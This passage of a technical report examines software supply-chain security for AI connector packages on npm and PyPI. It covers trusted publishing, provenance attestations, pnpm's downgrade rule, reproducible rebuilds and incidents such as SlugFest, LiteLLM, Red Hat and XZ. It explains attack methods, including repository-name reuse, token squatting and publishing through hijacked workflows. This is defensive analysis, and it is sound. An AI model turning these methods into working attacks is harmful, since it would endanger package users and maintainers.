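npm's second attestation partly answers an objection in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Sigstore's log shows who signed a file but not which registry delivered it, so the same signed file looks identical on two registries. A statement from the registry itself supplies the missing fact, at least for packages on npm.

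Neither registry's work obliges the installer on a user's machine to check anything.

### The tokens that stayed behind

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored publishing token, but it doesn't revoke existing ones. npm accepts those until the maintainer chooses a setting that disallows them, so a project can adopt trusted publishing and still be vulnerable to the kind of theft that hit LiteLLM in March.

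For more than a year, npm's restrictions also gave maintainers practical reasons to keep a token. A package could have only one trusted workflow, which was inconvenient for projects that published test versions separately. GitHub lifted that limit in September 2026 (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). Maintainers also needed a token to move tags such as "latest" until the end of that month, when GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) announced that a trusted workflow could move them too. The new permission is off by default, which is sensible because anyone who can move "latest" can send users back to an old version with known flaws.

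npm has meanwhile made stored tokens less useful to thieves. Under the rules in GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), new tokens with publishing rights last seven days by default and 90 at most. npm also plans to stop tokens from publishing directly without two-factor authentication in January 2027, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026). Projects that still need a token can use one that only "stages" a release, which a maintainer then approves with two-factor authentication.

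### Control of the workflow becomes decisive

npm's documentation stated that the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", but the TanStack attack showed that anyone who can run code in the approved workflow can take one and publish.

In a June 2026 attack on Red Hat, someone took over an employee's GitHub account, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker avoided code review by pushing commits with no link to the projects' normal history, and used those commits to start workflows that requested OIDC tokens. The attack produced malicious versions of at least 32 packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week.

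The attacker never touched the protected main branches. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that npm trusted a workflow filename on any branch, so the attacker could put a file with the right name on a temporary branch. The packages had valid provenance, which correctly recorded that branch. A user who compared it with the expected branch would have refused the release, although the same check would not have stopped the TanStack release.

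npm's settings have no field for a branch. A maintainer can instead require a GitHub environment, restrict that environment to the main branch and make a person approve each job that uses it. An intruder with an owner's rights can remove these restrictions, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

In September, after the Red Hat case, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that CloudSEK had linked another campaign to an npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance.

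Some experts prefer to keep a person in the publishing process. OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* calls publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with strong two-factor authentication, the most secure choice for many projects, and recommends it especially for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. However, users then get no provenance from a build platform, and malware on the maintainer's computer could alter the package before upload.

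Staging avoids much of this trade-off. A trusted workflow builds and submits the package, but npm does not release it until npm's malware scan has finished and a maintainer has approved it. If TanStack's workflow had only been able to stage releases, the malicious code could have submitted packages but not released them. Maintainers approve releases on npm, so an attacker could not approve one using only stolen GitHub tokens like those in the October LiteLLM attack. The maintainer still has to notice that the submitted package is malicious.

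### The reused-name flaw of October 2026

Trusted publishing also depends on the registry identifying the right repository. In October 2026, the security company Bloom disclosed that npm could fail to distinguish a repository from a later one with the same name. Bloom called the flaw SlugFest, after "slug", the term for an owner and repository name such as example-mail/connector.

GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the OIDC token, but npm compared only names. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, a stranger could create a new one under the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename and publish the maintainer's package without stealing a password or token.

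The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw affected only settings that had never been used to publish a release, because npm recorded the permanent number at the first successful release. npm did not check settings when a maintainer saved them, so a project that kept publishing with a token would have seen no error and could easily have forgotten them.

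Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined monthly downloads, according to Zorz (2026) in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. That is an average of several hundred downloads per package. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, told Zorz that the count included only names that a stranger could claim. GitHub permanently retires the names of some well-used repositories when their owner's account is renamed or deleted. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) says the company doesn't retire every old name because that would inconvenience users.

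Bloom tested the full attack on its own package and repositories. The release received valid provenance that named the attacker's repository. That repository had taken over the old name, so a user who compared it with a link in the package's older documentation might have seen a match. Fulcio's certificates for GitHub jobs also contain the permanent number, so a verifier that had recorded the genuine number could have told the two repositories apart.

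Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. According to Bloom, GitHub stopped replying after 8 July despite six further messages. GitHub announced the fix on 2 October. New settings now expire after 48 hours unless the workflow publishes successfully in that time. A successful publish ties the settings to the repository's permanent identity. Changing the repository starts a new 48-hour period. A stranger who takes over a name within those two days can still exploit it, but forgotten settings no longer stay exploitable for months.

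GitHub told Zorz that unvalidated settings "can no longer authorize publishing". It did not say in that statement whether npm had also tied older, already used settings to a permanent identity. The Hacker News' account suggests that npm had, since the flaw ended at the first release.

Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages. An exposed package could still be clean, so this is not evidence of an attack. Bloom also estimated that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Bloom sells protection against this risk, but its estimates suggest how a hijacked package could spread without a person choosing it.

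Boost Security credits the researcher Tal Skverer with disclosing the underlying problem, the reuse of GitHub names, in February 2025. In 2026 GitHub began adding permanent numbers to the main identity field of its tokens, so that every service that compares this field would benefit. Boost Security's *Sleeper Squats* describes a mistake in the first version, which joined name and number with a hyphen, as in "octocat-123456". Because that is also a valid organisation name, an attacker could register it in advance and obtain tokens in the old format that matched the victim's new identity. GitHub withdrew the feature about an hour after receiving the report and later reintroduced it with an "@" sign in place of the hyphen.

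### What practitioners found difficult

*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews of about 50 minutes each with 17 security practitioners from 13 companies. Thirteen participants said their organisations used Sigstore, and the other four used different signing tools. The researchers coded the interviews by theme. When two of them independently coded the same transcript to test the method, they agreed 89% of the time.

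Eight participants praised how easy Sigstore was to use, and others liked not having to manage keys. The main complaints concerned large or private installations:

- Six had trouble with the public log, mostly because it could expose sensitive information about company software or was hard to use on isolated networks.
- Six found the documentation incomplete or out of date, especially for running a private copy of Sigstore.
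- At least five mentioned delays or limits on the number of signatures.
- Three wanted dedicated support.

Only one participant complained about the work of monitoring the log. Kalu and colleagues doubt this is good news, because hardly anyone mentioned monitoring or witnesses. They suggest that practitioners may not be using these safeguards or may not realise how important they are. If so, many organisations rely on the log to expose misuse without anyone checking it.

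The sample is probably biased towards Sigstore. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and a related open-source project, and some participants had helped to develop Sigstore. A follow-up survey was meant to test the findings more widely, but after five months it had only seven usable responses. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which kinds of problem arise than of how common they are.

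Most of these complaints matter little to someone who publishes an open-source connector from GitHub, because npm and PyPI's publishing tools handle the signing automatically. Some have also become less serious. Sigstore's current tools can verify a signature offline, using the proof stored with it, and *Rekor v2 GA* lists support for the new log in Sigstore's Go, Python and Java software. The same tools can protect some of what a connector downloads. NVIDIA adopted Sigstore-based signing for AI models in its catalogue in July 2025, so a connector that fetches one can check its signature before loading it.

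npm does not generate provenance for connectors built in private repositories, and signing them through the public Sigstore service would reveal the names of repositories and workflows. Companies can instead run a private Sigstore, but only two of the participants had managed to do so.

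## How many releases carry provenance and who checks it

Provenance protects a connector's user only if the release has it, a program checks it, and a failed check stops the installation. Most packages on npm and PyPI have no provenance, and the standard installers do not check for it.

### Attestation rates

Published provenance rates range from 2% to just over half, mainly because the sources count different things. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) checked the newest file of every package in four registries. PyPI (2025) counted uploads, and *I audited the top 50 npm packages* covered the most downloaded packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026.

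| Population | Share with provenance or another attestation |
|---|---|
| All packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems, May 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| The 50 most-downloaded npm packages, April 2026 | 12% |
| Regularly updated npm packages, September 2026 | 51.4% of popular ones, 25.9% of a random selection |
| Regularly updated PyPI packages, September 2026 | 48.3% of popular ones, 25.6% of a random selection |

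The PyPI percentages in the last row combine three of Santos-Grueiro's samples. Abandoned packages lower the rate for a whole registry, while projects that release often, usually by automated workflow, raise the share of uploads with provenance. The rate is low among the top 50 npm packages partly because some of them rarely change. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, about half of the popular candidates had too few recent releases to qualify.

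These counts don't weight packages by downloads. The top-50 audit comes closest, and it found no attestation on @types/node, which has 290 million downloads a week. Packages this popular are mostly installed as transitive dependencies, so a connector whose own release has provenance will often install libraries that have none.

### MCP servers and other AI packages

Nobody has published an attestation rate for MCP servers. Kraishan describes signing and provenance as "largely absent" from the ecosystem but did not measure them. AgentScore, a company that scans MCP packages, reported in *MCP ecosystem security pulse April 2026* (2026) that most of the 316 npm packages it monitored lacked provenance, but gave no exact figure.

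The closest available figures to a provenance rate describe publishers. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Island found a single maintainer for 84% of packages with a known maintainer count. Of the packages with an identifiable owner, 92% had no link to an organisation that GitHub had verified. Neither figure can be used to estimate the provenance rate, because a lone maintainer can publish with provenance from an ordinary GitHub workflow. Kraishan found a usable GitHub address for 79.4% of the servers in the MCP Registry, so most of their authors could start publishing provenance without moving their code.

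The AI package LiteLLM has attested its releases unevenly. It adopted attestations after the attack of March 2026, but Santos-Grueiro counts 56 genuine releases that it published without them within 90 days of the attack.

### What installers and connector clients check

| Program | Default | What the user can add | Effect of a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Does not check provenance | The command "npm audit signatures" | A report after installation |
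| pnpm | Does not compare evidence | The setting "trustPolicy: no-downgrade" | Installation stops |
| aube, a smaller installer for npm packages | Refuses weaker evidence, with 12 exceptions | Further exceptions | Installation stops |
| pip and uv | Do not check attestations | A separate verification tool | A report from that tool |
| ToolHive, a program that runs connectors in containers | Checks images from its own registry | Strict mode | A warning, or a refusal in strict mode |

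npm also displays provenance on its website. npm's *Viewing package provenance* tells users to look for a green check mark beside the version number. Someone who pastes a launch command from a guide never sees that page. The audit command doesn't suit such users either. To run it before the connector starts, they would have to install the connector in a small project of its own, as with a lockfile.

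*PEP 740*, the standard behind PyPI's attestations, makes no recommendation on whether installers such as pip should verify them. Pulp, which makes software for private registries, directs users to separate tools, sigstore and pypi-attestations, for verification. PyPI (2024) decided to verify attestations at upload after finding that nobody could verify many of the older PGP signatures on its files. That check stops forged attestations, but files with no attestation still pass. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, can add its own signature to a package, but according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, installation does not enforce that signature by default.

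AI applications that start connectors through npx or uvx inherit these defaults. Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* criticises MCP tools for not checking the data npm exposes about who published a package. Archestra has a commercial interest because it sells a product for managing connectors, but its criticism is consistent with the launch commands in the official guide.

ToolHive comes closer to the full SLSA check. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* explains that ToolHive's registry stores the expected repository, workflow, type of build machine and certificate issuer for a connector. ToolHive compares an image's provenance with these values before starting it. By default, however, it only warns about a mismatch and starts the connector anyway.

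### Refusing weaker evidence than before

So few packages have provenance that an installer can't require it from all of them, but it can refuse a release whose evidence is weaker than an earlier release's. pnpm introduced such a rule in November 2025 and leaves it off by default.

In version 10, pnpm gives each release a rank: 2 if it came through trusted publishing, 1 if it has only provenance, and 0 if it has neither. It refuses release v if

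rank(v) < the highest rank of any release published before v.

Suppose the mail connector has used trusted publishing since version 1.4.2, and a thief then steals an old publishing token.

| Version, in order of publication | How it reached npm | Rank | Highest earlier rank | pnpm's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.2 | The project's trusted workflow | 2 | None | Installs |
| 1.4.3 | The thief, with the stolen token | 0 | 2 | Refuses |
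| 1.4.4 | The thief, with the stolen token | 0 | 2 | Refuses |
| 1.3.9 | A maintainer, by hand, to fix an older version | 0 | 2 | Refuses |
| 1.4.5 | The thief's code, inside the trusted workflow | 2 | 2 | Installs |

Version 1.4.4 shows why pnpm checks the whole release history. If it compared each release only with the one before, 1.4.4 would pass because 1.4.3 also lacks provenance. The rule wrongly flags version 1.3.9 and misses the attack in version 1.4.5.

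pnpm 10 applies the rule only when it selects a version, so a bad release already in the lockfile still gets through. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm rechecks the lockfile as well.

### How Santos-Grueiro tested the rule

Santos-Grueiro ran pnpm with the rule switched on and requested the newest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and of 997 others drawn at random from recently updated ones. He also reconstructed 12 attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which someone had used stolen credentials to publish malicious releases, 41 in all. The study also covered every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026. To see what information such rules can use, he collected about 75,600 releases of 1,181 packages from five registries.

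The registries expose very different records. The table shows, for three of his samples, the share of packages that had each kind of record on at least one release.

| Registry | Name of the publisher | Record of the build or trusted publishing | Signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 100% | 43% | 100%, but the key is npm's own |
| PyPI | 40% | 40% | None |
| Maven Central (Java) | 100%, but only the project's registered name | None | 99%, PGP keys |
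| crates.io | 100% | 13% | None |
| RubyGems | None | None | None |

RubyGems and Maven Central offer Sigstore signatures through separate services, but only about 6% of the sampled RubyGems releases and 0.1% of the sampled Maven Central releases had one. PyPI names a publisher only when the upload has an attestation, so users cannot see which account used a token to upload a file.

### What the rule catches

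The rule can flag an attack only if an earlier release had stronger evidence. In the advisories, this was true of 289 of 1,654 attacked packages, or 17.5%. The figure is uncertain because two large campaigns account for about half of those 289 packages. When Santos-Grueiro allowed for this clustering, the 95% interval ran from 6.5% to 43.9%.

The rule flags 17 of the 41 reconstructed releases. These come from five of the 12 attacks, including the March 2026 attack on axios. Comparing each release only with its predecessor would have flagged five releases. The rule does not flag the malicious LiteLLM and telnyx releases from the same month, because neither package had earlier evidence to compare them with.

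Even the figure of 17 may be too high. The registries had deleted the malicious files, so Santos-Grueiro reconstructed their records and assumed that none carried evidence. He also judged that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 through with the access they already had. For 13, provenance from any repository would have been enough, because pnpm checks that evidence exists but not which repository it names. For the two axios releases, the attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could have registered a different trusted workflow.

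A strict one-day cooldown did better on the same attacks and would have blocked 36 of the 41 releases, whatever their evidence. pnpm applies a cooldown strictly when the user sets its length explicitly. The rule flags the other five releases, which belonged to eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core, so the rule is most useful against malicious releases that are still available after the waiting period.

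### False alarms from hand-published fixes

With the rule on, pnpm 10.29.3 could not install 16 of the 1,000 popular packages (1.6%) or 76 of the 997 recently updated ones (7.6%). Dependencies caused nearly all of these failures. A single release caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages.

That release is version 6.3.1 of semver, a library that compares version numbers and is downloaded about a billion times a week. In June 2023 its maintainers released version 7.5.2, with provenance, to fix a security flaw. A month later, one of them published the same fix by hand for people still on version 6. pnpm orders releases by date, so it compares 6.3.1 with the version 7 releases and rejects it as a "possible package takeover".

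A pnpm user asked for a separate history for each major version. A maintainer replied that someone with a stolen token can publish to any release line, as the axios attacker did with version 0.30.4. In Santos-Grueiro's replay, separate histories removed at most 59 of the 92 failures but let through three of the 17 malicious releases.

Another option exempts releases older than a set age. This cleared every failure among popular packages, because the releases responsible were all nearly two years old or older. It doesn't exempt a fix that a maintainer publishes by hand today. It can also accidentally disable the check. If the age limit is no longer than the cooldown, every release old enough to install is already exempt, except in packages that skip the cooldown. This was the case in 157 of 588 repositories that set both.

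Newer versions of pnpm rank a staged release above an ordinary trusted one, and this stricter ranking creates new false alarms. If a project stages one release and then returns to its usual workflow, pnpm blocks the later releases.

Users mostly deal with false alarms by listing exceptions. Kochan's *pnpm 10.22* showed how to exempt one version while still checking all others. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had enabled the rule, and 994 of them exempted semver 6.3.1. Another 290 exempted whole packages, which is riskier because someone who exempts all of axios to get the genuine 0.30.3 also allows the attacker's 0.30.4.

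aube has the rule on by default and takes this risk for its users. aube's *Trust policy downgrades* lists 12 packages as built-in exceptions, by name and without a version, which in aube's own settings exempts every release. One is eslint-config-prettier, whose four malicious releases of 2025 the rule would otherwise have flagged.

### Comparing the signer's identity

Santos-Grueiro also applied SLSA's "trust on first use" to the signers of 165 packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases. When he compared the full identity, including the branch or tag, 75.8% of the packages triggered an alert. When he left out the branch and tag, 13.9% did.

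He recommends comparing the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and also comparing the branch for projects that maintain several versions on separate branches. Comparing the branch also matters for attacks like the one on Red Hat in June 2026, which would not have changed pnpm's ranks.

None of the 41 reconstructed releases had a Sigstore signature, so comparing signers flagged none of them. Comparing signers therefore complements the downgrade rule but cannot replace it.

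### Silence when the pipeline is captured

When attackers take over a project's release pipeline, their malicious versions carry provenance evidence of the same rank as the legitimate ones. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted workflows, and pnpm's rule flags none of them. TanStack's malicious releases of May 2026 had the same kind of evidence as its clean ones.

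In December 2024, attackers released malicious versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 of Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition, through the project's workflow. They then uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with a token that nobody had revoked. A downgrade rule would have flagged only the later pair. Python's installers had no such rule, but Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the attestations let responders trace the malicious activity during and after the attack.

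Santos-Grueiro concludes that, under every version of the rule, blocking fewer maintenance releases means missing more attacks. A maintainer's recent manual fix and a thief's upload can leave the same records, and none of the versions he tried could distinguish them. A drop in evidence is a reason for a person to look at the release, but it doesn't prove an attack.

### Why provenance is still optional

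A registry that refused uploads without provenance would protect everyone, including people who start connectors with npx and have never changed a setting. Neither npm nor PyPI does this. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says that the company meant trusted publishing to spread "organically" and now strongly encourages it because attackers are not waiting. GitHub is pushing publishers toward it mainly by restricting the alternatives. RedMonk lists shorter token lifetimes, an end to the oldest kind of token and stronger login among the measures GitHub announced after the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025.

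One objection to provenance is that it depends on a few build platforms. npm provenance began in 2023 as an option for builds on GitHub Actions (GitHub, *Introducing npm package provenance*). Datadog Security Labs' later *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* lists two accepted providers for trusted publishing. In a 2024 forum discussion, *Are We PEP740 Yet?*, participants worried about dependence on Microsoft, which owns GitHub. William Woodruff, who helped write PEP 740, replied that most of the 360 most popular Python projects were probably on GitHub already.

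His reply addresses the concern about effort better than the concern about dependence. PyPI has since started accepting organisations' own GitLab installations and identity services. In practice, the choice of service has changed little so far, as nearly all the signing identities in Santos-Grueiro's samples came from GitHub Actions.

Compulsory provenance would also create work for volunteers. Datadog Security Labs points out that even a project on an accepted platform may have to change its permissions, its build jobs and the way it handles credentials. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) says that Python projects already using trusted publishing will probably not have to change anything. But someone who publishes a small connector from a laptop would have to learn to run a release workflow safely, and the TanStack attack showed that even experienced maintainers can get this wrong.

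Old packages are the hardest case, because nobody can add a truthful build record to a file from years ago. Santos-Grueiro replayed 18,225 stable npm releases against a policy requiring each one to carry evidence from a repository the package had used before. The policy rejected 16,235 releases when applied to all of them, but only 152 when applied to each package from its first release with evidence onward. A registry could therefore require provenance only from projects that have started using it, though maintainers would then have to send fixes for older versions through the same pipeline.

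A useful requirement would also have to specify the right repository. Santos-Grueiro proposes that each package declare at the registry which repository and workflow may publish it, and whether maintainers may still upload by hand. The registry would reject any release that didn't match this declaration.

npm and crates.io already let a package refuse uploads by token, and 18 of the 26 sampled Rust packages with trusted publishing had chosen to. That setting would have stopped the 20 of 41 reconstructed releases for which the attacker had only a token. The attackers behind the other 21 controlled a maintainer's account and could have switched it off. Santos-Grueiro suggests that registries delay such changes and record them in a public log, so that users have time to react before a release under the new settings reaches them.

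## Rebuilding a package from source and comparing

An attacker who controls the build pipeline can attach valid provenance to a malicious file, and most packages have no provenance at all. Rebuilding can help in both cases because it does not depend on the publisher's pipeline. Someone outside the project builds version 1.4.2 of the mail connector from its public source code on their own machines and compares the result with the file on the registry. If an attacker added code during the build or the upload, the rebuilt file will lack it.

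A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical file. An outsider rebuilding a package from npm or PyPI usually has to work out all three first. Solarin and colleagues therefore call an artifact "verifiable" only if someone can recover this information from the artifact and public records, then produce an equivalent copy. Linux distributions such as Debian build packages on their own machines and keep the necessary records. npm and PyPI accept finished files from publishers, so they have no authoritative record of how the files were built.

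### Why two honest builds differ

Two people can build the same harmless source and get different files. In a 2026 talk at the FOSDEM conference, Suozzo, an engineer on Google's open-source security team, described several of the causes listed in this table.

| Cause | What happens | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The package records when the build wrote each file | Use a fixed date, such as the date of the source commit |
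| File order | The machine's language settings affect how it sorts files | Use one sorting rule everywhere |
| Folder names | The program contains the path of the folder where someone built it | Tell the compiler to leave the path out |
| Tool versions | A newer tool generates slightly different code | Install the original version |
| Number of processors | The build adapts to the machine | Fix the number, if the build allows it |

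Rebuilders can ignore some differences instead of removing them. Solarin and colleagues accept three kinds of match: identical bytes, identical files inside a differently packed archive, and files that differ only in a fixed list of metadata that does not run. That list has to be narrow. An npm package's package.json contains install scripts and dependencies as well as a harmless description, so a tool that ignored the whole file could miss an attack. The researchers treat the loosest kind of match as evidence that the artifact came from the source, but not as proof that every ignored difference is safe.

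### An attempt to rebuild 34,005 packages

Solarin and colleagues wrote a program that looks for a package's source commit, installs the build tools named in its files, builds it and compares the result with the published artifact. They ran it on 34,005 packages from Crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems, using each package's newest artifact as of May 2026. Because attestations are so rare, they sampled attested packages separately. The final sample had 16,005 packages with attestations or similar publishing records and 18,000 without.

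The table shows the results for packages without attestations. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Share of the sample that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |

The sample left out packages that linked to no public repository. Depending on the registry, 14.7% to 42.4% of packages had no valid repository address, so an outsider would not know which source code to rebuild. If npm's share is in that range and all such packages count as failures, only about 16% to 23% of npm packages without attestations would pass. These figures are minimums, because a person or a better program could rebuild some packages that this one could not.

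Attested packages did much better. On npm, 72.4% of rebuilds finished and 73.2% of those matched, so 53% of the sample matched. But the attestations themselves contributed little. When the researchers rebuilt the same packages without using the recorded commit, the share that matched fell by only 1.5 percentage points on npm, 3.6 on PyPI and 0.8 on Crates.io, and rose by 0.9 on RubyGems. Attested packages did better mostly because the projects that publish attestations tend to have more orderly releases.

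The commit recorded in a package's provenance can point to the wrong source. Some release jobs change the version number, commit that change and then publish, but the provenance lists the earlier commit that started the job.

### What caused the mismatches

Finding the source was the main obstacle for packages without attestations. Crates.io did best partly because its packages usually contain a record of their source commit. Once the commit was known, most remaining failures came from broken builds or missing dependencies.

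To explain why completed rebuilds differed, the researchers examined 134 artifacts in detail and identified 185 causes. They used a coding agent for much of this work, but accepted a cause only if correcting it brought the two files closer together. Three causes accounted for 61% of the total:

- The rebuild used different versions of build tools or dependencies (47 cases).
- The project's build job had edited the source before packaging it (38 cases).
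- The build job had generated extra files that the standard build command does not create (28 cases).

In one case, the publisher had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python-like code into C, and the rebuild used 3.2.6. The generated C files differed although nobody had tampered with anything.

When the researchers reran the projects' own release workflows for 210 packages from Crates.io and npm, the result improved for five. Only one of those changed from a mismatch to a match, and it did so because the workflow specified the right version of a build tool.

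A mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. Nearly half of the completed npm rebuilds in the unattested sample failed to match, so a service that raised an alarm for every mismatch would produce too many false alarms for a real attack to stand out. Packages with compiled code are especially hard to reproduce because their contents depend on the compiler, its settings and the operating system.

### Google's OSS Rebuild

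Google runs a public service that rebuilds packages so that users do not have to. Suozzo (2025) announced it in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, with SLSA Build Level 3 provenance for thousands of packages. Publishers do not have to change anything, even if they release from a laptop. If Google can rebuild the package, it signs an attestation that includes the build recipe, which anyone can use to repeat the test.

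Google's *OSS Rebuild* project page lists npm, PyPI and Crates.io and states that Google rebuilds only the most popular packages. In his 2026 talk, Suozzo added RubyGems and Debian to the list. A widely used library in a connector's dependency tree may therefore have a Google attestation, but a small connector probably does not. Users also have to look up the attestation with a separate program, because npx and uvx do not check for one.

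Solarin and colleagues compared OSS Rebuild with their own program on 600 packages, 100 in each group below.

| Group | OSS Rebuild matched | The researchers' program matched |
|---|---|---|
| Crates.io, already covered by OSS Rebuild | 27% | 86% |
| Crates.io, other popular packages | 0% | 74% |
| npm, already covered | 46% | 39% |
| npm, other popular packages | 34% | 43% |
| PyPI, already covered | 26% | 66% |
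| PyPI, other popular packages | 25% | 23% |

The researchers compared their own program with one version of Google's OSS Rebuild, which they ran themselves, so Google's staff might have got better results from it. OSS Rebuild did better on covered npm packages because it has hand-maintained recipes for JavaScript that goes through several processing steps. For 39% of the packages, neither program produced a match, so running both would still leave large gaps.

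### Distributors that supply their own builds

A distributor can build a package from source and give users its own copy instead of the publisher's, as Debian and Nix do. The distributor's build doesn't have to match the publisher's exactly, because users never run the publisher's file. SLSA notes that this also protects users from a compromised pipeline. For example, the poisoned cache at TanStack would not have affected a distributor that built the same source on separate machines.

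The protection applies only to people who download from the distributor. A launch command copied from a connector's guide normally fetches the package from npm or PyPI, even on a computer that runs Debian. Users also have to trust the distributor's machines and wait for the distributor to build each new version.

### LiteLLM 1.107.0 as a test

Wang confirms that in October 2026 the attacker made LiteLLM's release system build from a malicious repository. The public source was clean. Singh used hashes to compare every file in the release's source archive with the public repository, and found no public commit that contained the malicious addition.

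The attacker had added one line to the build settings that copied an extra folder into the seven packages for Linux, macOS and Windows, putting three malicious files in each. The source archive on PyPI contained the added line but not the folder. The public repository had neither, so a rebuild from it could not have produced the three files.

A rebuilder would also have found harmless differences, because a rebuild from the public tag v1.107.0 would not have matched the release exactly even without the attack. The tag pointed to a commit from 06:59 UTC whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0. The release's source archive matched a commit from 08:50, apart from the extra folder's setting and edits to four other files. The edits to those four files also appear in the legitimate version 1.106.2.

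LiteLLM's packages also contain compiled Rust code, which the project packs with a tool called maturin. Solarin and colleagues found that rebuilds of such packages match far less often than rebuilds of pure Python ones. A test that reported only "match" or "no match" might well have rejected clean LiteLLM releases too.

A list of the differences would have been much more useful. A rebuilder could have rebuilt version 1.106.2 in the same way and ignored the differences that appeared in both versions. The three new files would have remained, including one that made Python run code every time it started.

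Anyone who repeated the altered release workflow could have fetched the attacker's code again and obtained a match. Solarin and colleagues avoid this by using standard build commands, which makes them less dependent on a possibly compromised workflow. The rebuilder also has to start from LiteLLM's official repository.

### Could a rebuild have finished in time?

PyPI offered the malicious LiteLLM release for 104 minutes. Solarin and colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes per artifact to diagnose the differences by hand. If a reviewer took that long over LiteLLM, an automated system would have had 44 to 74 minutes to detect the release, build it and compare the files for a warning to come before PyPI blocked the download. For the warning to come before LiteLLM's own discovery, about 80 minutes after the upload, the system would have had 20 to 50 minutes.

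A service could plausibly have met those limits if it started immediately and built just one of the seven packages, but probably not if it had to work through a long queue. One build would have been enough because the three files were in every package. An automatic rule against unexpected start-up files would have saved the reviewer's time.

Even a fast warning would not have helped people who had already installed the release. To protect everyone, the registry or installer would have to hold each version until a rebuild was complete. Solarin and colleagues suggest that registries begin by publishing rebuild results and warnings, then require closer matches from popular or security-sensitive packages. Requiring a match from every package now would block a large share of legitimate releases.

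### Malicious code in the source

Rebuilding a package tests whether it comes from its source, not whether the source is safe. In the AsyncAPI attack of July 2026, the attacker injected malicious code through a GitHub commit, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised Asyncapi Npm Packages* (2026). Someone who rebuilt the packages from that commit would have reproduced the malware.

The MemTensor attack of September 2026 is less clear. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), a news summary based on foreign reports, says that the attacker committed malicious code directly to MemTensor's repository through a maintainer's account. *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites a more specific finding by the security company SafeDep, that the attacker's commits made the release workflow leak its publishing tokens.

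These accounts can both be true, but they have different consequences for a rebuild. If the commits contained the malware, a rebuild would match the published package. If they only contained code that stole the tokens, and the attacker then uploaded packages made elsewhere, a rebuild would lack the malware and differ from the published package.

### Tools and inputs that both builds share

A trojanised compiler can add the same malicious code to the publisher's build and to the rebuild, so the files match. The same is true of a malicious dependency that both builds download and pack into the artifact. Installing exactly the publisher's tool versions removes harmless differences between the files but makes it more likely that both builds use the same bad tool.

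A rebuild can match a compromised package when both use the same compromised source archive, as happened with XZ Utils, the Linux compression tools. Suozzo explained that the attacker hid part of the backdoor in the public repository and put the trigger only in the source archive released for distributors. Debian built its package from that archive, so rebuilding from the same archive reproduced the compromised package exactly. Comparing the archive with the repository could have revealed the trigger.

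OSS Rebuild now also monitors builds in a sandbox, logging every download and tracing which programs read and write which files. In the XZ case, this would have shown that the build read test files even though its tests were switched off, and that builds of earlier versions had not read them. Monitoring can also reveal inputs missing from a dependency list. In one npm installation, Suozzo's team found a large download from GitHub, outside the npm registry, with no guarantee that the address would always supply the same file.

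Suozzo acknowledged that the warning signs in XZ are easier to see with hindsight. The method is also limited for languages such as Python and Java, where much of the activity takes place inside one running program and is hard for the monitor to trace to a particular part of the code.

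## Hosted connectors and automatically updated extensions

Lockfiles, provenance and rebuilding all depend on a file that the user can download. A hosted connector provides none, because it runs on the vendor's machines and the AI application sends it requests over the internet. The vendor can change the code between one request and the next, so the user cannot stay on an older version or use a cooldown to delay a new one.

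According to its changelog, the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, and every request now carries its own protocol version and client details. Two requests in the same conversation can therefore reach different machines running different code.

### What the client can see

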